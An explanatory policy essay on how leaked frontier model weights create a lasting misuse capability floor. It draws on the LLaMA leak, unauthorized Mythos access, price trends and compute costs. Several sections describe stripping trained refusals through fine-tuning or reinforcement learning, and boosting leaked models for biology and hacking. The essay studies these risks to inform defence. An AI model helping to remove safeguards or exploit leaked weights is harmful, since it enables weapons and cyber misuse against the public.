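# The permanent capability floor created by a leaked hazardous AI model

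## What a leak of model weights is and why it cannot be undone

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of weights, which determine almost everything it can do. Developers train the model by running vast amounts of text through thousands of specialised chips, then save the weights as a set of files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model or modify it. A leak happens when the files become available to people the developer did not choose and cannot cut off.

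If a leaked model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, the leak may matter for much longer than the model's commercial life. Newer models soon overtake it and its price falls, but it remains just as useful for harm because its weights don't change and nobody can recall the copies. Such a leak would therefore set a capability floor, a level of ability that every later misuser can obtain, however carefully developers guard the models that follow. Parts of this thesis are close to certain and parts are open to dispute. In particular, the copies may last indefinitely but stop making a difference if equally capable models become free to download anyway.

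Model weights are worth stealing because building a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 750 words. Rebuilding the model from nothing would require the chips, the training data and the developer's methods, whereas someone with the weights needs only the computing power to run them and the model's architecture, which is the way its parts connect. RAND adds that a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

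The concern centres on frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. Developers choose how far to open such a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) places the choices on a scale. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people use it through an app, or their software sends requests to the company's servers. At the open end are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. A leak moves a closed model to the open end of the scale without its developer's consent.

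Closed models have safeguards to keep them from helping with harm. Some, such as filters and monitoring, run as separate software on the developer's servers and check what goes into the model and what comes out. A thief who copies the weights does not get this software. Other safeguards are part of the weights. For example, a model refuses a request for a bomb recipe because its developer trained it to. The thief does get these trained refusals, but fine-tuning can remove them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it is also used for ordinary purposes such as adapting a model to a minority language or to legal drafting.

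### What the developer loses with the only copy

As long as a developer holds the only copy of a model's weights, every request passes through computers that it controls or has arranged to use. The developer can therefore monitor use, ban people and repair the model for everyone at once. Anthropic keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also banned and reported accounts after finding that users had misused Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes this outcome partly to the company running a closed system. When a host fixes a flaw, each user gets the fix with their next request.

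The host can also withdraw the model. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a US export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both for all customers, though it disputed the government's reasons and said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the commercial model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed the shutdown the next day. A host can also cut off only some users. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that some early testers of a preview version, including the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept their access, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access.

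None of this works on a copy that somebody else holds. The copy runs on that person's machine and sends nothing back, so the developer sees no requests and has no account to close. The holder can refuse to install a repaired version, and a misuser who wants to keep the flaw will refuse. Switching off the company's servers doesn't affect the copy. Governments also lose a means of control. The June directive worked because there was one company to send it to.

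### Access, theft and public availability

News coverage tends to confuse three events with quite different consequences: someone uses a hosted model without permission, someone steals the weights and keeps them private, or the weights become public. The first happened to Anthropic in the spring of 2026.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let about 40 organisations use a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since the announcement. Tech Brew (2026) also dates the break-in to 7 April. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos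 AI model*, the group got in by combining the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor with information from an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. They reportedly built simple websites with Mythos and attacked nobody. Bloomberg's source said they could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relayed on 23 April that the group still had access. "Leaked" in the title is misleading, because the group was using Mythos through a contractor's environment and nothing in the coverage suggests that anyone copied the weights. Anthropic could therefore have ended the group's access by cancelling credentials. VKTR, a trade publication, noted that the company had not confirmed doing so.

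Sixteen days is still a long time to have access to such a tool. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used a preview of Mythos to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities, and an attacker could have spent those days collecting flaws to exploit. Anthropic could not have taken back anything the group had already learned. But once the host notices this kind of intruder, the intruder can no longer query the model and keeps only the answers it already has.

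David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, went further and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He inferred this from how easily the group succeeded and gave no direct evidence. His claim could mean that Chinese operatives had used someone else's account, which Anthropic could close, or that they had copied the weights, which they would then have permanently.

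That second possibility is theft, and its effect on the floor is delayed and uncertain. A state intelligence service that steals a model and guards it well has permanently raised its own abilities, but a lone criminal elsewhere gains nothing unless the stolen copy gets out in turn, because an insider sells it, another thief takes it or the service publishes it. Even a small yearly chance of this adds up. If the chance were 5 per cent every year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability that the copy had escaped within ten years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and within twenty years about 64 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure, and it surely differs between a disciplined spy agency and a criminal gang.

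Bengio and colleagues write that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed and publicly documented case of anyone stealing a model's weights. But a thief who intends to keep the weights private has every reason to hide the theft too, so the absence of public cases is only weak evidence that no thefts have happened. Bengio and colleagues also judge that current protection may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

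When a model's weights become public, the capability floor rises immediately. This has happened with a model that was impressive for its time but not very dangerous by present standards.

### The LLaMA leak

LLaMA was a family of four language models from Meta, the parent company of Facebook. *Runaway LLaMA*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta began taking applications for access from researchers on 24 February 2023 and that the models leaked a week later. Meta had meant to vet each applicant and allow only non-commercial research. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that a member of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the files. A torrent is a link that lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. The leaker seems to have been someone with approved access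 rather than a hacker, because the torrent included a personal download link that Meta had issued.

Meta's attempts to contain the damage show how little a developer can do at this point. A programmer who goes by shawwn used that personal link to offer a faster download through *llama-dl*, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta closed the link within a couple of hours, but by then he had copied everything to his own storage, and he pointed the download there instead. A server in Chicago downloaded the complete set, 219 gigabytes, in under two hours.

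In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta asked GitHub to remove the project as an infringement of Meta's rights. GitHub applied the request to the whole network of 403 repositories, which consisted of the original and the copies other users had made of it. The project was shawwn's script for downloading the weights, so removing it made the files harder to find but did not affect the torrent or the copies people had already downloaded.

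Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers, and Fortune (2023) reported that it would continue its open research practices. In a US Senate letter of June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors", whereas a company can update and control a model that it hosts centrally. They also argued that Meta should have foreseen the leak because the protections were so weak. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution said the outcome was worse than either full openness or full secrecy, because most of the public still could not properly use the model but it was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

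The senators' view that a leak is permanent has since become close to standard. Bengio and colleagues write, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." They are discussing deliberate publication, but they add that stolen weights would pose similar risks, possibly without the mitigations that a responsible publisher might build in. RAND describes at least one known case in which "one of the most capable models of its time was irreversibly leaked", and says there may arguably have been two. It cites reports on LLaMA and on a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. RAND therefore sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is public.

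Taking down leaked weights does some good, but it fails against a motivated person, who needs to find only one surviving copy. For the worst kinds of misuse, that person is the one who matters. Bengio and colleagues say that removal from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, the main library of open-weight models, is a significant barrier for many casual misusers. One could reasonably object that "cannot be recalled" is too strong in practice, because files often disappear from the internet, and a torrent stops working when the last person sharing it loses interest. But more people would keep copies of a model famous for being dangerous than keep copies of most old files.

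The floor can be written down precisely. Let F(t) be the highest capability that a misuser can obtain at time t without anyone being able to withdraw it. Let B(t), the open baseline, be what that floor would have been without the leak; it rises whenever somebody publishes a better open-weight model. If the leaked model has capability C, then after the leak

F(t) = max(B(t), C).

C was larger than B in March 2023, when CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful publicly available language model, with results that matched or beat those of much larger models such as GPT-3. Meta has since published newer Llama models for anyone to download, and other developers' open-weight models are now much more capable than the original. The catch-up date is the day B reaches C. After that, anyone who kept the 2023 files still has them, but they no longer set the floor. The formula treats capability as a single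 number, although a model can be ahead in chemistry and behind in programming. It also holds C fixed, although fine-tuning can make a leaked model more capable than it was when it leaked.

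## Why a model's price falls while its use for harm remains

A company that sells access to a model earns money when the model is better, or better for the price, than the alternatives. Let C be the model's capability, as before, and let R(t) be the capability of the best rival on sale at time t for a similar price. The premium the company can charge depends on the gap, C − R(t). C is a property of the weights and stays fixed after training, but R rises whenever a competitor, or the company itself, releases something stronger, so the gap can close even though the model hasn't changed.

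Someone who wants the model for harm has much less reason to care about the gap. Writing a piece of attack software or following a dangerous laboratory procedure takes a certain level of help, T. If C is at least T, the model is good enough for the task, even when better models are on the market. T can rise, however, when defenders repair their software or governments tighten control over materials.

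Closed models on sale raise R, which lowers what customers will pay for an older model. They do not change the floor after a leak, F(t) = max(B(t), C), because only open-weight models count towards the open baseline B(t).

### GPT-5 as a worked example

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.0. Its weights have never leaked as far as anyone knows, but suppose they had leaked on its release date, 7 August 2025. C in the formula would then stay at 150.0 permanently. The table takes the baseline B from the scores of strong open-weight models on the same index and shows what the leak would have added on four dates.

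| Date | Open-weight model and its score, B(t) | Floor with the leak, F(t) | Added by the leak, F(t) − B(t) | A stronger closed model on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Qwen3-235B, 145.0 | 150.0 | 5.0 | none |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.6 | 150.0 | 3.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.4 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5, 148.4 | 150.0 | 1.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.7 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1, 150.7 | 150.7 | 0 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.9 |

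A leaked model can still set the capability floor months after it is commercially outdated. GPT-5 led the whole index for 61 days, and by April 2026 it was almost eight points behind a model from its own developer. But if it had leaked, a misuser who wanted a model that nobody could take away would have found nothing better for 243 days, about four times as long.

The true catch-up date could be some months earlier or later, because the uncertainty range is 147.3 to 156.3 for GPT-5's score and 147.3 to 156.8 for GLM-5.1's. It would also be earlier if a strong open model that the index doesn't cover had caught up first. The index mostly reflects tests in mathematics, science, programming and similar subjects, so a score of 150 doesn't measure how much help a model gives with a weapon.

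### How quickly a lead disappears

GPT-5's two-month lead was normal for the period. In the same analysis, Epoch AI measured how long each leading model stayed ahead. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models led between that date and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

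The count treats any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or roughly two points in seven weeks. That is much less than the uncertainty on a single model's score, so some of the changes of leader are probably noise. Epoch acknowledges that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. A model also keeps some customers after another passes it, because businesses build software around a model and are slow to switch.

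Even so, the lead is short relative to its cost. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated whether GPT-5 earned back its development cost. They had no separate accounts for the model, so they counted all of OpenAI's sales between GPT-5's release and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. They put revenue at about $6 billion and computing costs for paying and free users at about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of about $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of it. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch, so even the gross profit covered less than half of that spending.

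That comparison involves a fair amount of judgement. The $5 billion covers all of OpenAI's research in those months, some of which will have gone into later models, and the period starts in April 2025, when OpenAI released an earlier model, o3. Starting earlier would make the loss bigger. The revenue includes older products such as GPT-4o, so GPT-5 alone earned less. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have argued that each model pays for itself and that the losses come from building the next one. One estimate about one company can't refute that for the whole industry, and Sevilla and colleagues think that AI companies may well become profitable. They revised the figures in March 2026 after people familiar with the matter gave them new information.

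Competition shortened the time GPT-5 had to earn money. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", which is right about their commercial value but misleading about the models themselves. A power station loses value partly because it wears out, whereas GPT-5's weights could do everything in December that they could do in August.

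### What the same ability costs later

Another way to see the fall in value is to track the price of a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI chose a benchmark score and found the cheapest model that reached it at each date. When GPT-3.5 came out in November 2022, it cost $20 per million tokens. By October 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did at least as well on a test of general knowledge for 7 cents per million tokens, nearly 300 times less.

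Epoch repeated the exercise on six benchmarks and at various scores, and found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. Using only data from January 2024 onwards, the median was 200. These figures exclude reasoning models, which use far more tokens because they write out long intermediate working before they answer. Epoch also warned that developers may have trained models on the test questions, which would make a cheap model look as good as an expensive one when it isn't.

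Most of the 300-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance comes from newer models, not from cuts to the price of GPT-3.5 itself. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and tracked each model's price from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, those prices fell by only about 7 per cent a year. New models enter at about the price of the ones they surpass, or a little below, so customers get more for the same money. An older model therefore loses commercial value even though its list price hardly changes. If it leaks, its abilities remain just as useful to people who want to cause harm.

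Researchers disagree widely about how fast the price of a given ability falls. Zhu estimated a capability score for each model from thousands of benchmark results and found that the price at constant capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 59 per cent. Two of the eighteen monthly changes account for half of the decline, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, much faster than Zhu's rate but much slower than most of Epoch's.

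Epoch's and Zhu's estimates differ partly because Epoch tracked the cheapest model that could do the job, while Zhu estimated prices across the whole market, and partly because they cover different periods. Price per token is also a flawed measure, because people want finished tasks rather than tokens. A model that charges half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens costs more per task.

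The evidence on falling prices is weaker than some headlines suggest. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, using the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen; his three series disagree. His token counts come from a single round of measurement in summer 2026, and he had to apply them to every earlier month. He has withdrawn a result on price per task that he reported in an earlier version of the paper. His data include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they don't contradict the thirteenfold estimate.

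Other estimates suggest that costs fall more slowly on harder tasks. *The Price of Progress* cites work finding that the expected cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only about threefold a year on problems from the AIME 2024, a hard competition for American school students. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of running models will be a lasting burden, because a company pays it again with every use and can't spread it over many customers as it can the cost of training. Epoch AI replied that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance drops so quickly.

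Something that cost $10 at the start would cost about $4.65 after eighteen months at Zhu's rate and about 21 cents at the thirteenfold rate, although the two rates measure different things. A misuser looks for the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, which is closer to what Epoch measured. But the cheapest option is often a hosted model whose operator can watch the requests, so a careful criminal has to avoid it. None of the estimates covers harmful tasks.

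The speed of the price fall affects how many months of income the developer gets from the model, but it doesn't change the value of C, which is what matters for a lasting floor. Epoch AI has found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, and it infers that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

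### Do people keep using old models for harm?

A model that remains useful for harm might still go unused if misusers upgrade to newer models like everyone else. The old weights would then do little damage.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, came out with open weights in October 2022. In August 2024 Runway, whose Hugging Face page had been the main source of the files, deleted them. Image generators had been improving for nearly two years by then, so Runway gave up little of commercial value. The deletion broke some links and software that relied on them, but the model stayed easy to get because people who had already downloaded it still had it, and other users put copies back online.

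The harm that most concerns investigators here is synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) states that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making it, citing among other sources a 2024 report from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds this material online and works to have it removed. Offenders could try to trick hosted image generators, but those have filters and an operator who can report users. Control over the model seems to matter more to offenders than having the newest one.

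This is good evidence that open weights attract persistent abuse, but weaker evidence that offenders keep using old models. The finding covers open diffusion models as a group and doesn't separate the 2022 files from the many strong open image and video models published in 2025. Offenders may well have moved on to some of those. If they have, it is because someone else published a replacement that they could control in the same way. In that case, B has passed C in the formula, and the old files no longer set the floor.

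There is less evidence about text models. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have found versions trained for malicious tasks. But the number of modified models doesn't show much about who uses them. Many of the people who remove refusals want a chatbot that doesn't lecture them, and many uploads probably have no users. Nobody keeps a central log of what happens on private machines, so investigators mostly learn which model a criminal used when they seize a computer or when the criminal advertises it. Reliably ranking old text models by criminal use would therefore be very hard.

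Ordinary users, at least, don't abandon a model just because a better one exists. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b with open weights on 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5. The model scores 140.6 on the Epoch index, more than nine points below GPT-5, and it also trailed the best open models of the time. Casper and colleagues nonetheless report more than three million downloads a month. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, so this is not a count of users, but it suggests that not everyone moves to the top-ranked model.

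Rescorla (2026) argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that existing models are already good enough to be useful to attackers. He writes that open models trail the best closed ones but are already powerful enough for many applications, and that sophisticated users can run them without restrictions. He concludes that society has to manage much of the risk downstream, by limiting the damage from misuse. This is a security specialist's judgement in a working draft, and he gives no count of cases. His argument rests on the same reasoning as the threshold T. If today's open models are good enough for fraud or fake images, a criminal has no pressing need for next year's models.

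### From abuse images to weapons

The history of image generators is a poor guide to the risk from weapons. An image generator can produce a finished abuse image, and the crime needs nothing more. A biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a language model can help with only some of the steps. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was good enough to produce abuse images in 2022, but whether any text model, old or new, is good enough to help make a biological weapon has to be tested directly.

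Abuse images are also more visible than attempts to build a weapon capable of mass killing. Many people make the images, which circulate where investigators find them. Weapon attempts are rare, and a person who asks a model on a private computer for help leaves no record with a developer. Suppose, for illustration, that a leaked model doubled the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The chance of ten years without a successful attack would be 0.998¹⁰, or about 98 per cent, with the leak and about 99 per cent without it. A decade without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence that the leak was harmless.

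Image offenders also share modified models with each other, which keeps old files in circulation. A lone would-be poisoner has no such community and depends on copies kept by hobbyists, researchers or other kinds of criminals. A weapons-capable text model might therefore be harder to find after ten years than an image generator, though the person looking needs only one copy.

An old leaked model could remain useful for weapons longer than its general scores suggest, because developers can leave dangerous material out of the text they train new models on. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which this greatly reduced a model's knowledge of subjects relevant to biological weapons, as well as an attempt with gpt-oss that didn't work. If most publishers of open models learned to do it well, their new releases could pass a leaked model in mathematics and programming but remain behind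 it in dangerous biology. The leak would then still set the floor for weapons years after open models had caught up on a general index. A single capable developer could end that by publishing an unfiltered model, because B(t) is set by whichever open model knows the most.

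## Who can run a leaked model, and how it grows stronger after the leak

The formula for the floor, F(t) = max(B(t), C), holds the leaked model's capability fixed, but people can modify copies of the model and write software that gets more out of them. C is therefore only where the floor starts. Let C(t) be the capability of the best version of the leaked model that is publicly available at time t, together with the best tools for it. The floor becomes

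F(t) = max(B(t), C(t)).

C(t) can rise but not fall, since the original files stay in circulation alongside every improved copy.

Most of these improvements work on open-weight models too, so they also raise the open baseline, B(t). The leak adds more only if the leaked model gains more than open models. Even a small difference would matter. In the GPT-5 example, the baseline rose 5.7 points in 243 days, or about one point every six weeks. If modification had improved a leaked GPT-5 by two points more than it improved the open models, the open models would have needed about twelve more weeks to catch up.

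### Removing the refusals

Anyone with a model's weights can undo its trained refusals by rewarding compliance. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before the company published it, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well, and gave high scores to answers that complied with unsafe requests. The model's refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it kept its ability on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

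The researchers worked at OpenAI and had its training software, but removing refusals takes far less. Some developers have tried to make safety training resist tampering, but an attacker can undo current versions in minutes with a few dozen training examples, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published in August 2025. The attacker may not have to write the examples. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites research in which the safety-trained model itself produced them on request.

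According to Casper and colleagues, the best resistance that independent testers have confirmed lasts for several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A thief might also get a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests, because developers make such versions for their own testing. Wallace and colleagues used such a version of OpenAI's o3 as a comparison.

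Removing refusals doesn't teach a model anything, but it can greatly change its test results. On Gryphon Free Response, a long-form biology test, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's modifications, which also included training in biology, it outscored the human experts. C would therefore be much too low if it were estimated from the ordinary model. Tse and colleagues recommend judging published weights by what a well-resourced group could extract from them through fine-tuning, and the same reasoning applies to leaked weights. They also cite evidence that the gap between the safeguarded and the stripped model widens as models grow.

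### Training it in a speciality

Fine-tuning on specialist data can give a model new abilities as well as uncover existing ones. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. They then took that attacker's role and trained gpt-oss further in biology and hacking.

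For biology, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while it reasoned and to answer questions from a mix of public and private datasets. In initial experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to spot them. Building some of the datasets took more expertise than a novice would have.

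The model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing, but it still trailed the experts at debugging protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, a strong open model of the time. The versions trained for hacking also scored below o3 overall. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

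This is some evidence that fine-tuning a well-trained model brings only moderate gains. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so Wallace and colleagues expected further training to improve particular skills but not to change general ability dramatically. A leaked frontier model would probably have had similar training, leaving less for an attacker to add.

But gpt-oss started well short of the danger line, and a moderate gain matters much more for a model that starts just below it. The experiment also shows only what one team achieved at one time. People who hold a leaked model can keep trying for years, using training methods that didn't exist when it leaked, and only one attempt has to succeed if the person responsible shares the result.

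### Better tools around the same weights

A model can also do more without any change to its weights. Agent software, for example, lets a model run programs, search the web, keep notes and delegate parts of a job to other copies of itself. Programmers keep improving this software for commercial reasons, and someone misusing a leaked model can attach much of it to that model.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains. It expressed each improvement as the increase in training computing power that would have produced the same result. For example, a calculator is worth a factor of 5 if it lets a model match one that has no calculator but took five times as much computing power to train. Most of the techniques studied were worth more than 5, and some more than 20. Toolformer,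 a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on several kinds of question, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train.

The one-off cost of these techniques was typically below 1 per cent of the cost of training, and sometimes below 0.01 per cent. For GPT-4, which RAND reports cost $78 million to train, those percentages would be $780,000 and $7,800. Some techniques also make the model much more expensive to run. One kind of agent software was worth a factor of more than 10 on a programming test but cost about 80 times as much per use.

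Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other people's published results, without running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the gains were limited to particular kinds of task.

The figures are now a poor guide to what a leaked model would gain, because developers have since built several of the techniques into their models. In 2023, asking a model to think step by step was worth a factor of more than 9 on many tests. Reasoning models now do this by default, so a misuser can't gain that factor again. Wallace and colleagues took the most common answer from several copies of gpt-oss, a technique that had helped older models with mathematics, but it made no difference on two biology tests. They briefly tried extra software for hacking tasks and found it minimally effective. They did train the model to browse better, because earlier OpenAI work had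 found that web access substantially improved results in biology.

The tools available for a leaked model will nevertheless keep improving after the leak. Someone who runs a 2026 model in 2030 can use 2030 agent software. Davidson and colleagues note that some techniques only become effective once a model is large enough, so a new tool might help a leaked frontier model and do little for smaller open ones. But programmers will design 2030 software for 2030 models, and an older model may use it badly.

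### What it takes to run the model

The main obstacle to running a very large model is memory. A model runs quickly only if its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the processors, the graphics chips that do the calculations. A common format stores each weight, or parameter, in two bytes. Rounding the weights to fewer digits can shrink each one to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. A model with one trillion parameters would then need

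1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB.

Seven processors with 80 GB of memory each could just hold the 500 GB model. Eight are more realistic, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and servers commonly come with eight. Together they have 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB spare.

According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a larger model, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters in July 2026. The table shows the smallest number of 80 GB processors that could hold only the weights.

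| Bytes per parameter | 1 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB, 25 processors | 5,600 GB, 70 processors |
| 1 | 1,000 GB, 13 processors | 2,800 GB, 35 processors |
| 0.5 | 500 GB, 7 processors | 1,400 GB, 18 processors |

Few people own a machine like this, but many could rent one. Rental prices vary with the provider, the chip and the length of the contract. At an illustrative $3 an hour per processor, eight would cost $24 an hour, or about $580 a day. A million dollars, the low end of the budget that Wallace and colleagues gave their hypothetical attacker, would rent all eight for almost five years. Running a leaked model is therefore much cheaper than serious attempts to improve it. A user who can tolerate a much slower model can spend even less by keeping the weights in a computer's ordinary memory.

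The cost of running a given leaked model should fall over time, but probably more slowly than the prices in the previous section, which fell mostly because newer models replaced older ones. Someone running the old weights benefits only from better chips and better compression. For example, Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory, so four could hold the trillion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter.

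Distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one, also cuts the cost of running a model. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations improved it about as much as using 10 times more training compute, for about 2.5 per cent of the small model's training cost. Someone with a leaked model could use it to train a smaller copy that needs far less hardware, then share that copy. The copy would probably be less capable than the original, and might be much less capable in specialist subjects that the explanations barely covered.

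### Who can use it

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse published weights into four groups. Ordinary users don't modify a model; they rely on software and tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model with public tools on a single server. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agent software around it. Well-resourced actors have money, private data, expertise and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

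Much of the danger comes from how these groups depend on each other. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, and ordinary users can then download it without knowing how the team did it. The modified model can be useful to a poisoner even if the team intended no harm.

Tse and colleagues also write that the risk from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Sharing a stripped model removes most of the need for expertise but not the need for hardware. An ordinary user who downloads a stripped trillion-parameter model still needs about eight processors to run it at a reasonable speed.

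Somebody else can solve that problem too, by running the stripped model and selling access to it, so that the customer needs only a web browser and a way to pay. Police can stop a criminal service like this more easily than they can stop someone using the model on a private computer, since they can find the operator and seize the machines. But the service doesn't have to last long to be useful, and anyone else who has the weights can start another.

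Skill with AI models is only part of what makes someone dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Tse and colleagues would class a trained microbiologist who can't fine-tune a model as an ordinary user, but that microbiologist might get further with a stripped model than a skilled programmer who has never worked in a laboratory.

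Someone who can't afford to run a leaked model today can wait until the hardware is cheaper and somebody else has done the fine-tuning.

### What control over chips and hosting can still do

Once the weights are public, a misuser no longer needs the developer but still needs computing power from somebody. Governments can restrict sales of advanced chips and regulate the companies that rent them out or run models for customers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

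These controls can limit how many copies of a model someone runs, but they do much less to stop someone from running it at all. At the illustrative price of $3 an hour per processor, a thousand copies of the trillion-parameter model, each on eight processors, would take 8,000 processors and cost about $576,000 a day. Few groups could pay that, and a cloud company would probably ask questions if a new customer placed such an order. Chip controls could therefore hold back an attacker who wanted thousands of automated hackers working at once. But someone who wants help with a laboratory procedure may need only one copy for a few days, and no realistic restriction on chips would prevent that.

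The controls also currently have gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, new US licensing reopened a way for Nvidia to sell H200s to China, even as members of Congress grew more interested in restricting remote access to advanced chips through the cloud. Without such a restriction, a customer who can't buy the chips may still be able to rent them in another country. An earlier US proposal for reporting rules on cloud services never took effect.

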